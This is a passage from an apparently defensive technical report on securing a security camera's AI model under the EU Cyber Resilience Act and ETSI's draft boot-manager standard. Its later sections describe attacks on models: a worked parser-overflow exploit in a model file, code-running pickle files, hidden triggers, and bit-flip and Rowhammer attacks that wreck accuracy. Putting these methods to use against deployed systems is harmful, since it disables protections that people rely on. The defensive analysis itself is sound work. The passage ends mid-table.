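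Limiting the attack surface means removing entry points the camera doesn't need, such as the serial console, an unused web server or a boot manager setting that accepts commands from a text file. The AI software adds other unneeded entry points. A general-purpose inference runtime may support dozens of model formats and operations when the camera needs only one format and a few operations. Removing the rest leaves less code for a malicious model file to exploit.

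The camera also has to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to and changes to data, and let the user opt out. Useful entries would include model changes, failed signature checks and edits to the threshold. Logging every detection would be a poor choice because the log would show when the house is usually empty.

The remaining properties affect the model less directly.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the camera |
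|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale | The vendor updates warehouse stock, or has the camera update during set-up, if the runtime has a published flaw |
| Protection from unauthorised access | Each owner has separate login details, and the camera reports suspicious attempts |
| Data minimisation | The camera detects people locally and uploads only the clips it needs |
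| Availability of essential functions, even after an incident | The camera keeps recording if its model fails a check |
| Little harm to other devices and services | An intruder cannot easily use the camera to flood other systems with traffic |
| Reducing the impact of an incident | Isolation keeps a flaw in the web server away from the model, and separate keys keep one opened camera from exposing the rest |
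| Secure removal of data and settings | The seller of a used camera can erase its recordings and any faces it has learned |

The first row raises a problem specific to AI. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and calls it exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively in practice. The weakness that let printed clothes hide people from detectors arguably meets both definitions. A strict reading of the rule could keep every current person detector off the market, because no known defence fully solves the problem. That cannot be the intention, and the thirteen properties apply only on the basis of the risk assessment. A vendor could reasonably test its detector against published attacks, reduce the weakness as far as it can and tell buyers what remains. Annex II already requires instructions to describe known circumstances that may create significant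 cybersecurity risks.

### Duties after the sale

Part II of Annex I concerns the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities. The vendor has to:

- list the product's components and known vulnerabilities, including a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of at least the main software components
- fix vulnerabilities without delay
- test and review security regularly
- publish information about vulnerabilities once it has fixed them
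- run a policy for receiving and disclosing reports from researchers, with a contact address
- distribute updates securely, promptly and, for consumer products, free of charge

The vendor does not have to publish the bill of materials. The Act's definition of the bill refers to components in the product's "software elements" and does not mention model weights. The vendor could still list the model, with its hash and the public model it started from, which would help it find affected cameras when someone discovers a hidden trigger in that public model. If the vendor finds such a flaw itself, Article 13 requires it to tell whoever maintains the component.

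Regular testing has to be updated to cover new attacks. According to Orrick, repeating an unchanged set of tests at fixed intervals is not enough under the guidance. For the camera, a test set from 2027 would need new examples as researchers publish new ways to fool detectors.

The vendor must support the camera for as long as people can be expected to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. A camera that reaches the market in January 2028 would normally have support until at least January 2033, and an update from December 2032 would have to stay available until December 2042.

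These periods affect the design of signed updates. If an update's manifest expires after a year, cameras will reject the update from then on, even if it remains on the server for a decade. The vendor would need to renew the manifest or let the camera accept an expired security update with a warning. Rollback protection is less of a problem, because a camera that rejects an old update already has a newer one.

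A vendor may stop fixing an older software version if its users can move to the latest one without paying for the software or for new equipment. Suppose a camera vendor releases a larger detector that needs a faster NPU. Owners of existing cameras cannot run it, so the vendor would have to keep fixing the smaller model throughout its support period.

### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, well before most of the Act. They cover actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it damages, or could damage, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could introduce malicious code into the product or its user's systems.

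| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

The vendor sends each report through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users. The reporting period starts when an initial assessment establishes the exploitation or incident with reasonable certainty, as SCHUTZWERK explains. The platform does not yet record when that happened, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide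 to the Act. Vendors therefore need their own records to show that they reported on time.

An attacker who inserts an altered model into the vendor's release system would probably cause a severe incident under Article 14. The Act's introduction gives the example of malicious code in an update channel. Altered weights may contain no code, but they could still disable an important function, which is enough to make the incident severe.

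If a thief buys a camera and extracts its model, the vendor might have nothing to report until someone uses the stolen information against another person's camera. The thief owns the camera, so on a literal reading of the Act, nobody has exploited a vulnerability without the owner's permission. Good-faith research is also exempt from mandatory reporting, so flaws like those that researchers found in the Wyze and Tapo cameras would not in themselves trigger the reporting deadlines.

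The reporting requirement covers cameras sold years ago, including those whose support has ended. The other product requirements apply to a camera placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it on or after that date. New units of an old design must comply, but Orrick notes that the vendor can keep the design if a risk assessment shows that its existing protections are adequate.

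Breaching the essential requirements, or the manufacturer's duties in Articles 13 and 14, can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €600 million. The limits are €10 million or 2% for other infringements, and €5 million or 1% for misleading an authority or notified body. Very small and small companies do not face fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Under the Act's timetable, fines begin on 11 December 2027, fifteen months after the reporting duty, because the article on fines is not among the parts that apply early.

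### Product classes and proof of conformity

Every manufacturer has to show that its product meets the requirements, but how it may do so depends on the product's class.

| Class | Examples | How the manufacturer shows conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most products, probably including a factory vibration sensor | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Home security cameras, boot managers, operating systems, processors with security functions | Its own assessment if it fully applies recognised standards or an equivalent scheme, otherwise a notified body |
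| Important, class II | Hypervisors, firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | A notified body or suitable EU certification |
| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements, smart meter gateways | EU certification where the Commission requires it, otherwise the class II routes |

The home camera falls into class I because Annex III names security cameras among smart home products with security functions. The vendor may do its own assessment only for requirements where it applies harmonised standards, common specifications from the Commission or a suitable EU certification scheme. As of 27 July 2026, the EU had not published a reference to any harmonised standard for the Act, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. The European Commission's implementation page, *Cyber Resilience Act*, lists dates as late as 30 October 2027 for some of the standards, six weeks before the main duties apply. A vendor that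 needs certainty earlier may have to book an assessment by a notified body.

A notified body can examine the camera's design and sample parts, and the vendor then ensures that every unit matches the approved type. Alternatively, the body can assess the vendor's whole quality system, which may suit a company that sells many models and updates them often.

A camera's boot manager and operating system belong to class I, and if the camera isolates the model in a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor belongs to class II. Under Article 7(1), building such a component into the camera does not in itself move the camera into the component's class. A vendor can therefore add a hypervisor to protect its model without facing a stricter procedure solely for that reason, and a water-meter reader with a verified boot manager can remain an ordinary product.

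A product's class depends on its core functionality, meaning the main features that serve its intended purpose. A product that counts parts on a factory line would probably be ordinary even with the same lens, chip and detector, because it is not a smart home device with a security function. The vendor has to check that bought-in components do not weaken the product, whatever its class.

### Four ways to supply a model

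A model that comes with the camera is part of the product, so the assessment has to cover it. The Act defines software as "computer code", and it is debatable whether a file of weights fits that definition. The question matters little for a model inside a camera, because the integrity and confidentiality requirements cover data as well as programs.

Giving different cameras different versions of the model complicates the risk assessment. Orrick reports that manufacturers may reuse one assessment for a family of similar products if the differences do not affect their cybersecurity. To do so, a vendor that distributes 20 variants of its detector to make attacks harder would need to show that all 20 are about equally secure.

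If the camera downloads a model later, the vendor's update process has to protect it. According to Orrick's description of the guidance, distinct modules become separate products when a manufacturer offers them for separate purchase, licensing or subscription. A parcel detector sold for €3 a month could therefore need its own documentation and conformity assessment.

The definition of software matters more when another company sells a model for the camera. A model compiled into machine code is easy to describe as software, but a plain file of weights is harder to classify, and its seller might argue that the file is only data. Accepting that argument would leave a gap in the law's protection, since altered weights can disable a detector as effectively as altered code. Orrick, SCHUTZWERK and *Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the IT company noze, report nothing in the guidance that settles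 this question.

The summaries disagree about the server that delivers the model. Orrick reports that infrastructure for distributing security updates counts as the manufacturer's internal system and not as part of the product. SCHUTZWERK treats an update service that the manufacturer runs as part of the product. Both rely on the Act's concept of remote data processing, which has three conditions:

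1. The processing takes place at a distance from the product.
2. The manufacturer designed the software, or someone else did so under its responsibility.
3. Without the processing, the product could not perform one of its functions.

An ordinary update server seems to fail the third condition, because the camera keeps detecting people with its current model. Orrick's reading therefore looks more natural for that case. A camera that must download its model or obtain the decryption key at every start depends on the server, so the vendor should probably treat that server as part of the product. Even if an update server is outside the product, the vendor must still distribute updates securely under Part II.

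The camera could instead send images to a model on a server. If the vendor developed the service and the camera needs it to detect people, the service is part of the product, even if it runs on rented computers. The CRA generally does not apply to a website where people upload pictures for analysis, because the company supplies no software for the user to run.

If the vendor relies on a general image-recognition service that another company developed independently, that service would normally fail the second condition. SCHUTZWERK says the same of a third party's standard storage service, but stresses that the manufacturer still has to assess the dependency. Responsibility is less clear if the camera's vendor trains its own version of the other company's model and the other company runs it. None of the three summaries includes an example of this arrangement.

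### When a retrained model counts as a new product

A substantial modification is a change made after the product reaches the market that affects its compliance with Part I of Annex I or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. Supplying the modified product counts as placing a new product on the market, and whatever the change affects needs a new conformity assessment. SCHUTZWERK explains that, under the guidance, a change's effects determine whether it is substantial, regardless of the version number or the amount of code involved. The number of altered model weights is therefore irrelevant too.

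According to the Act's introduction, a change in purpose is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the initial risk assessment. A software update is also substantial if it alters the nature of the hazard or increases the risk, but a security update that lowers the risk and leaves the purpose unchanged is not. noze reports two examples of substantial changes from the guidance: adding remote connectivity, and changing encryption protocols in a way that affects compliance.

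None of the three summaries reports an example of a retrained model, but the general rules suggest the following answers for the camera.

| Change | Probably substantial? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More night footage in training, same task | No | The purpose stays the same, and the risk should not rise |
| Training to resist deceptive clothing | No | This is a security update, even if every weight changes |
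| Recognising named people | Yes, unless the first assessment covered it | The purpose changes, and the camera processes more sensitive data |
| Accepting spoken or written instructions | Often | A new input gives attackers another way in |
| Learning from each owner's footage | Depends on the first assessment | The vendor can plan for this learning, but an attacker may feed the camera misleading examples |

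The vendor has an incentive to describe likely retraining in the first assessment, with limits on the task, inputs and error rates, because a retrained model within those limits would be much easier to defend as a foreseen change. Limits that allowed almost anything would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

SCHUTZWERK suggests reviewing the security effects of every release, starting with changes to interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments and dependencies. This works well for ordinary software, but a release that replaces only the weights changes none of these, even if the new model has a hidden trigger or is worse at detecting children. The vendor would have to compare the behaviour of the old and new models, including on hostile images, before concluding that the risk has not risen.

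A substantial modification also means reconsidering the support period, though according to Orrick the modification does not automatically restart or extend that period. If a vendor added face recognition in 2028 to a camera sold in 2026, the Act's requirements would begin to apply, but Orrick reports that the vendor would not have to bring the whole camera into compliance.

The law can also treat others as the manufacturer. A security company that retrains the detector to recognise faces and resells the cameras would take on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole camera if the change affects its overall security. A homeowner who installs a different model for private use would not, because they are not putting the camera on the market.

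### Radio equipment rules and the AI Act

A camera with Wi-Fi is also radio equipment. EU rules from 2022 require certain kinds of radio equipment to protect networks, personal data and privacy, and to protect against fraud. The CRA's requirements include all the elements of these older rules, and according to its introduction, the Commission is expected to repeal or amend them. Existing EU type-examination certificates for cybersecurity under other product laws remain valid until 11 June 2028 unless they expire sooner or those laws provide otherwise. Orrick cautions that such a certificate helps only with the risks it covers, so a certificate for the camera's privacy protections would not show that the vendor handles vulnerabilities properly.

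The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for AI systems, with the strictest for those it classes as high-risk. A detector that reports only whether a person is in a garden is probably not high-risk, but a version that identifies people by their faces might be, depending on its use. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

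Article 12 of the CRA spares manufacturers from proving the cybersecurity part twice. A high-risk product that falls under both laws counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if three conditions hold:

- The product meets the requirements in Part I of Annex I.
- The manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities meets those in Part II.
- The EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement of compliance, demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that the AI Act requires.

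For these products, the risk assessment should also consider attempts to change the AI system's behaviour, including poisoned training data and adversarial attacks. Oesch and colleagues classify hostile inputs under robustness, but the European Union lists them here under cybersecurity. The vendor of a high-risk face-recognition camera would therefore have to address clothing or glasses designed to deceive the system in its CRA assessment, even if its engineers consider them a robustness problem.

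Accuracy and robustness remain separate requirements from cybersecurity. If the camera regularly mistakes one resident for another at dusk, even perfect signatures and encryption will not fix that.

High-risk products normally follow the AI Act's conformity procedure, which in some cases lets manufacturers assess their own products. Even then, under Article 12 of the CRA, if the camera would need a notified body under the CRA because its vendor has not fully applied recognised standards, it still needs one for the cybersecurity requirements.

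*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as some biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. Article 12 of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, so for nine days some manufacturers will have to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement without being able to rely on Article 12. The Commission may still issue guidance on how the two laws interact.

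## What the draft European standard for boot managers asks for

The CRA doesn't mention verified boot, so a manufacturer may leave it out if the risk assessment supports that choice. European standards supply more detail, and the most relevant here is ETSI's draft standard for boot managers, EN 304 623. In its June 2026 version, a boot manager that can receive code updates must verify what it starts, but one that nobody can change does not have to. Following the standard is voluntary, but the camera's vendor would find it hard to justify doing less.

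### How a standard gains legal weight

ETSI describes its draft as "one voluntary means of conforming" to the Act. The finished standard gains legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. This "presumption of conformity" lasts only while the standard stays on the Commission's list of cited standards.

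The presumption of conformity also extends only as far as the standard's scope. EN 304 623 covers the properties in Part I of Annex I, while a separate standard, prEN 40000-1-3, will deal with vulnerability handling. EN 304 623 applies to boot managers, not to the cameras that contain them. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists separate ETSI drafts for boot managers, operating systems and smart home security systems. A camera vendor would need the smart home security standard to gain a presumption for the camera, but the boot manager standard would help it choose and test a component. The boot manager standard matters more directly to companies that sell boot managers, because these are class I products, whose makers need a notified body unless they apply a recognised standard or an equivalent scheme.

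As of late July 2026, the Official Journal had not cited any standard for the Act. The first standard came out on 18 November, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A standard published by a standards body creates a presumption of conformity only once the Official Journal cites it.

| Standard | Subject | Status in 2026 |
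|---|---|---|
| EN 40000-1-1 and 1-2 | Vocabulary and general principles | Published on 18 November |
| prEN 40000-1-3 | Vulnerability handling | Draft in June |
| prEN 40000-1-4 | Generic security requirements | In development |
| EN 304 623 | Boot managers | In public enquiry in the summer |
| EN 304 626 | Operating systems | In public enquiry in the summer |
| prEN 50765 and 50766 | Processors and microcontrollers with security functions, and tamper-resistant ones | Drafts in June |

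The two published documents passed their formal vote in early October, according to the product-safety company IBF Solutions. They give manufacturers a common framework for managing security over a product's life and leave detailed requirements to later standards. The generic requirements in prEN 40000-1-4 could be more useful to the camera's vendor. This draft builds on EN 18031, the existing security standards for radio equipment, according to the regulatory information company Compliance & Risks, so a vendor that already follows those standards for its Wi-Fi cameras would already have done some of the work. The testing company Applus Laboratories expects the product-specific standards to refer to the draft.

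National standards bodies collected comments on ETSI's June draft for boot managers over the summer, with Lithuania's enquiry running from 2 July to 31 August. Poireault reported that comment periods for the 17 drafts would end between mid-September and mid-November, and that final versions were due by December 2026. The wording could therefore still change, and in mid-November, following the boot-manager draft did not give a product a presumption of conformity.

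### Three kinds of boot manager

ETSI sorts boot managers by their capabilities into three "use cases". Each has a security profile that determines which requirements apply.

| Use case | Profile | Defining features |
|---|---|---|
| UC-IMM, immutable | Low | Hardware makes the code and trust anchors unchangeable. Updates and network boot are not permitted. |
| UC-VER, verified and updateable | Medium | Verified boot, code updates, logging, and a way for the device maker to install keys |
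| UC-HW, hardware-assisted | High | Everything in UC-VER, plus hardware for key storage and cryptographic operations that protects the root of trust from remote software attacks |

The Act starts from the risk, but the draft standard gives a boot manager the same profile whether it runs in a toy or a factory robot. ETSI's reason is that boot managers range from 256 bytes of code in read-only memory to complete UEFI systems, and their makers often can't predict where customers will use them. The device's manufacturer therefore has to account for the difference in risk in its own assessment.

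The draft standard requires a risk assessment for every boot manager. If the assessment identifies a risk that the applicable requirements don't address, the maker must add its own measures.

UC-IMM has the lowest profile because a boot manager without updates, network boot or security settings gives an attacker very little to exploit. But nobody can repair it, so its maker has to record this as a remaining risk, along with the date of the last vulnerability assessment before sale and the measures that compensate for the lack of updates. ETSI also assumes that whatever the immutable boot manager starts is immutable too. If it starts a replaceable copy of Linux, the low-risk reasoning covers only the boot manager, not the running system.

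### Where the camera fits

The draft covers the camera's boot manager in flash storage but not its boot ROM, because ETSI leaves code fixed in the silicon to the standards for chips. The boot manager receives updates, so the vendor cannot declare it as UC-IMM.

It already meets most of the conditions for UC-VER. It verifies the operating system and accepts updates, and burning the key's hash into the fuses at the factory counts as key provisioning. The vendor may have to add logging, but a log that is lost when the power goes off appears to be enough, since ETSI lists "volatile logging" as one form of the capability.

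With a suitable chip, the camera could qualify as UC-HW. ETSI's definition of a hardware security component includes trust anchors in unchangeable storage, if the protection is as good as that of a dedicated security chip. The camera's fuses may meet that condition. The processor would also need hardware support for the cryptographic operations. Makers are supposed to declare the highest use case whose conditions they fully meet, so a vendor that buys a better chip also takes on stricter requirements.

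UC-HW adds protection against software that steals keys, which ETSI acknowledges UC-VER cannot stop. This matters most if the camera uses secret keys to start, because an attacker has no reason to steal a public key stored in the fuses.

### Whether verified boot is compulsory

ETSI considers booting without cryptographic checks appropriate where physical security provides the main protection, or for devices such as sensors if the risk assessment finds that the data they store or transmit does not justify verification. Simple checksums may still catch accidental corruption, but they don't stop an attacker.

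The three use cases are narrower than that passage suggests. For example, a vibration sensor's boot manager that accepts updates but verifies nothing cannot be UC-IMM, which rules out updates, or UC-VER, which requires verified boot. A maker must declare one of the three use cases to use the standard, so it cannot use the standard for this boot manager. Adding measured boot would not help. ETSI classes measured boot as an optional function that enlarges the attack surface, whereas it counts verified boot among the features that improve security.

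The draft deliberately pairs verification with updates. If someone steals the signing key for a device that verifies its software but cannot be updated, there is no remedy. Updates also need verification, because otherwise there is no assurance about what the device installs.

What follows depends on the product:

- The maker of the vibration sensor can probably ignore the standard. The sensor is an ordinary product, so the company may assess it alone and justify unverified boot in its documentation.
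- A company that sells the same boot manager separately would need a notified body, unless another recognised standard or scheme covered it.
- The camera's vendor has a much weaker case for unverified boot, because its own risk assessment points towards a check at every start.

Some in the industry include verification in their description of a boot manager. 3BL Media's *Security Highlight*, an article on the draft, describes the boot manager as a function that ensures a device runs only approved code and "cannot be hijacked for malicious purposes". It also places the boot manager in the main chip, with cryptographic functions, sensors and one-time-programmable registers. This fits a well-equipped UC-HW product but not a 256-byte program in read-only memory, and ETSI promises nothing as strong as "cannot be hijacked" even for UC-HW. Companies that sell secure chips and boot software benefit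 if customers believe that the law requires these products, which is a good reason to check such descriptions against the text.

The industry's reading is nevertheless close to right for most connected consumer products. Few manufacturers can give up updates, because the Act requires them to fix vulnerabilities for years after the sale, and the draft requires an updateable boot manager to perform verification. But this requirement applies only to manufacturers that choose ETSI's route, and a manufacturer may show by other means that its product is secure enough.

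### The main requirements

Many of the requirements match good practice in verified boot. The table gives the ones that matter most for the camera.

| Subject | What the boot manager must do | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Verification at each start | Check the integrity and authenticity of every stage, back to a trust anchor, before handing over control | Medium and high |
| Failed checks | Refuse to continue with the failed component, and never fall back automatically to a mode with weaker checks | Medium and high |
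| Rollback | Reject older versions of boot stages and configuration | Medium and high |
| Rollback counters | Keep them in hardware-backed or tamper-evident storage | High |
| Secret keys for verification | Use a different key in each device | Medium and high |
| Updates | Install the whole update or none of it, and return to the last working version after a failure | Medium and high |
| Measurement | Record a hash of each stage in hardware-protected storage before starting it | All, if the product has measured boot |

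Products that verify only at installation must check each update package instead of every stage at each start.

ETSI's draft standard forbids outright any shared secret keys for verified boot. The rule applies to devices that verify software with a message authentication code. If every camera used the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one could approve software for all of them. The ban would not have covered the Tapo C200's shared private key, which protected network connections.

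ETSI allows several ways to deliver a trustworthy update. The usual one is a signature that the boot manager verifies itself. A device too limited to verify signatures may check only a hash, provided the maker compensates, for example by restricting access to the update interface. Other options are an authenticated connection to the update server, local installation by authorised staff, and verification by a trusted part of the underlying platform.

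The medium profile requires rollback protection but does not specify where the version counter must be stored. A camera could keep the counter in ordinary flash storage, where an attacker with a flash programmer might reset it. The high profile closes this gap, which gives the camera's vendor a practical reason to prefer a chip that qualifies for UC-HW.

The draft also prepares for changes in cryptography. By default, boot managers must use algorithms from a list agreed by the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, or others that satisfy set conditions. Certain boot managers must also be able to require two signatures made with different algorithms. This would suit the transition to quantum-resistant signatures, because an attacker would need to break both. But this requirement, like those to support new algorithms and replacement trust anchors, applies only if the trust anchor can change.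 The camera, with a single key's hash burned into its fuses, is therefore exempt from all three. The exemption is understandable because fuses can't be rewritten, but this design would also have the most trouble if its algorithm failed.

The draft standard also requires every boot manager to handle dates after 2038, when clocks that store the time as a 32-bit count of seconds overflow. A camera sold in 2028 could easily still be in use by then.

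Each requirement comes with a test that ends in a pass or a fail, which makes the standard much more concrete than the Act. For the factory reset, the tester:

1. fills the boot manager's storage with settings, extra trust anchors and log entries
2. tries to start a reset without authorisation, which must fail
3. performs an authorised reset
4. reads the raw storage to make sure that none of the added data can be recovered
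5. confirms that the original trust anchors and default settings are still there

ETSI also settles a point the Act leaves open. Restoring the secure default settings does not mean restoring the factory firmware, because rollback protection controls the firmware version separately.

### What ETSI leaves to other parts of the device

ETSI assigns run-time monitoring, application isolation, network security and later patching to the software that the boot manager starts. It assumes that this software is comparably secure. Even an operating system with many vulnerabilities would not make the boot manager fail its assessment.

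When it hands over to the operating system, the boot manager must clear passwords and secret keys from memory and leave on only the hardware that the operating system needs. ETSI's examples include devices that can access memory without going through the processor. The camera's NPU is one of these, so a cautious vendor might keep it off until Linux has set limits on the memory it can reach.

A larger omission is that the draft sets no requirements for resisting physical attacks, even though ETSI puts consumer devices in its "hostile" category of physical environments. Even UC-HW "does not imply resistance to advanced physical attacks", such as side-channel analysis, fault injection and opening the chip's package. ETSI assumes that the chip provides whatever resistance its maker claims. A boot manager maker that relies on the chip must state what it needs from the chip and keep evidence that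 the chip provides it. The camera's vendor should ask to see that evidence.

The exclusion also affects verification. ETSI requires a design that prevents time-of-check to time-of-use attacks, except when the attacker physically manipulates the storage, for example with a device wired between the flash chip and the processor. The boot manager must also load each component into protected memory before verifying it, which covers much of this gap. This requirement applies only if the hardware supports it, so a vendor choosing a cheap processor should check for that support first.

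### Operating systems, chips and AI models

ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), an interim draft of EN 304 626 from April, covers the operating system that runs after the boot manager finishes. Unlike the boot-manager draft, it organises its 16 use cases by type of device and setting. They range from a Bluetooth speaker to a server with many untrusted users, and each has its own required measures. The internet-connected "smart home" device is the closest match for the camera.

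The draft has 21 groups of technical requirements. Several apply after start-up, including those on limiting the effects of memory errors, preventing unauthorised access to sensitive data in memory, and reducing the impact of an incident. Another group covers the integrity of stored data, which could include a model file. ETSI warned in April that it expected substantial changes before publication, so the groups indicate the subject matter but are not yet a checklist.

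The two chip standards cover the hardware beneath the boot manager, with prEN 50765 for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security functions and prEN 50766 for tamper-resistant ones. ETSI explains that a boot manager running on such a chip inherits its resistance to physical attack, and points to a section of prEN 50765 for the requirements on individual components. The draft's table of physical threats matches fault injection, hardware tampering, reading out flash or ROM, and misuse of debugging interfaces to one or both standards. The table omits side channels, although ETSI recommends countermeasures elsewhere in the draft.

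A chip standard can only partly protect the camera, because its flash storage is a separate part. A tamper-resistant processor cannot stop someone from unsoldering the flash chip and reading it, but it can protect the encryption key if the vendor encrypts the contents.

AI models do not appear in the boot-manager draft's requirements or in the headings of the operating-system draft's use cases and requirements. ETSI describes the chip standards in terms of resistance to attack, without mentioning models.

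The boot rules can still cover a model, depending on how the vendor packages it. On a small microcontroller, the boot manager may start a single application with the model's weights built in, in which case verifying the application also verifies the model. On the camera, the model is a separate file, so a boot manager could pass every test in EN 304 623 while the camera ran an altered model.

The vendor could adapt ETSI's tests to the model. For example, it could cut the power halfway through a model update and check that the camera restarts with a complete, approved model. It could also try to install an older signed model, which the camera should refuse, and change one weight in storage, which the camera should detect before it uses the file.

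## Whether a check at start-up protects a model that is changed later

A camera that checks its model at every start may run for months without restarting, and the check does not run again until the runtime reloads the model. In the meantime, an attacker can replace the model, exploit a flaw in the software that reads it, or change its weights in memory.

### Taking over a process after start-up

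If an intruder takes over the camera's web server, the danger to the model depends on how the vendor has divided up the software.

If the web server can write to the model's directory, the intruder can put a different model there and wait for the runtime to reload it. A runtime that checks the signed manifest at every load will reject the replacement, but one that relies only on the boot checks will accept it. Temporary directories, like the one that held the Wyze cameras' AI files, are especially exposed because many programs can usually write to them.

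If the web server and the detector run under the same user account, the intruder can often write directly to the detector's memory. The model file stays intact, so checking its signature again does not detect the change. An intruder who controls the whole operating system can do the same to any model outside a TEE, and can also switch off the signature check.

A restart clears such changes, but an automated attack can return through the same bug as soon as the camera is back online.

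### Flaws in the code that reads model files

A model file describes layers, their dimensions and the operations that connect them. The runtime's parser, which interprets this description, can contain bugs. Some formats also contain program code. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, can compile code stored in the model file as it loads, as Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) mention in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. Loading a file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to share models, can run commands chosen by the file's author.

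An attacker can exploit a carelessly written parser even with a file that contains only numbers. Suppose a file declares a table of 65,536 by 65,537 one-byte weights. The true size, 4,295,032,832 bytes, is too large for a 32-bit counter, which wraps round to 65,536. The parser reserves 64 KB of memory, then copies in everything the file supplies. The excess overwrites neighbouring data and may let the attacker take over the runtime.

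Signing the model prevents most such attacks if the runtime checks the signature on the raw file before parsing it. The code that reads the manifest still has to process unverified data, so it should be short and simple. A signature doesn't help on a device, such as a development board, that lets customers load their own models.

### How much one bit can change

An attacker can also damage a model without replacing it, by changing a few of its stored bits. The effect depends on the number format.

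A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

The exponent bits of 0.5 are 01111110, or 126, which gives 2^−1. Flipping the top exponent bit produces 11111110, or 254. The weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38, and can outweigh every other input to its neuron.

In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Flipping the top bit of 5 (00000101) gives 10000101, or −128 + 4 + 1 = −123. If each step represents 0.01, the weight changes from 0.05 to −1.23. This is the largest change that one flip can make to an 8-bit weight, so 8-bit models usually still work fairly well after random flips.

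However, most 8-bit models keep a few numbers in higher-precision formats. For example, biases, the constants that a network adds to each neuron's sum, are often 32-bit integers. Flipping the second-highest bit of a bias changes it by about 1.07 billion steps, although each step is smaller than a step in a weight. Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in an 8-bit image classifier, ResNet-18. One flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median loss from a flip in an 8-bit weight was zero.

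### From thirteen flips to one

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) reports the best-known early result. Its simulated attacker knew the model's weights and had a sample of the images the model usually processes. Flipping 13 well-chosen bits out of 93 million lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Language models are much larger but have proved no safer. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating and repairing such damage, cites an attack that cut an 8-bit Llama 3 model's accuracy from 67.3% to 0% with three bit flips. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models on four-option multiple-choice questions. In the 16-bit versions, a single flip lowered accuracy from between 53% and 77% to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had presumably stopped giving valid answers.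 Restricting the attack to 8-bit weights made it harder in one case, where Gemma3-12B took five flips to fall from 64% to 4%.

The search considered only bit flips that kept the weight within its layer's normal range. For example, a check for extreme values would miss a change from 0.5 to −0.5 in a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1. The damage may also be hard to see in the output. *TFL* (2026) describes an earlier attack, SilentStriker, that makes a language model's answers wrong but leaves them fluent.

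Attackers may not need a copy of the device's own weights to find damaging bits if its vendor started from a public model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, selected 64 damaging bits in the public language model Llama-2-7B. They then flipped the corresponding bits, one at a time, in three models that combine Llama-2-7B with image recognition, and every flip cut accuracy by at least half. Vulnerability differs a lot between models, however. The same selection method found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that reduced accuracy by even a tenth when flipped.

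These experiments changed the bits in software, but an attacker can also change them in real memory using a technique called Rowhammer. Main memory stores bits as electrical charge in rows of cells, and accessing one row very rapidly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some bits flip. The attacker must run a program on the same machine but does not need permission to write to the victim's memory.

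In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) achieved this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics processor. Flipping one bit lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 80.26% to 0.02%. They could flip only eight bits in the four memory banks they tested, and none on two other NVIDIA processors. They also assumed error correction was off.

Abumandour and colleagues demonstrated an attack that requires knowing the model's structure but not its weights, and needs no test data. It targets the small high-precision numbers, where almost any bit flip helps the attacker. One target was an 8-bit MobileNetV1 that decides whether a picture contains a person, which is close to what the camera does. An average of 5.3 flips cut its median accuracy from 85.4% to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. The attack took 24 to 32 seconds on an Intel server, and fewer than 3% of attempts crashed the victim program.

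| Experiment | Model | Flips | Accuracy before and after | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | ResNet-18, 8-bit | 13 | 69.8% → 0.1% | Simulation |
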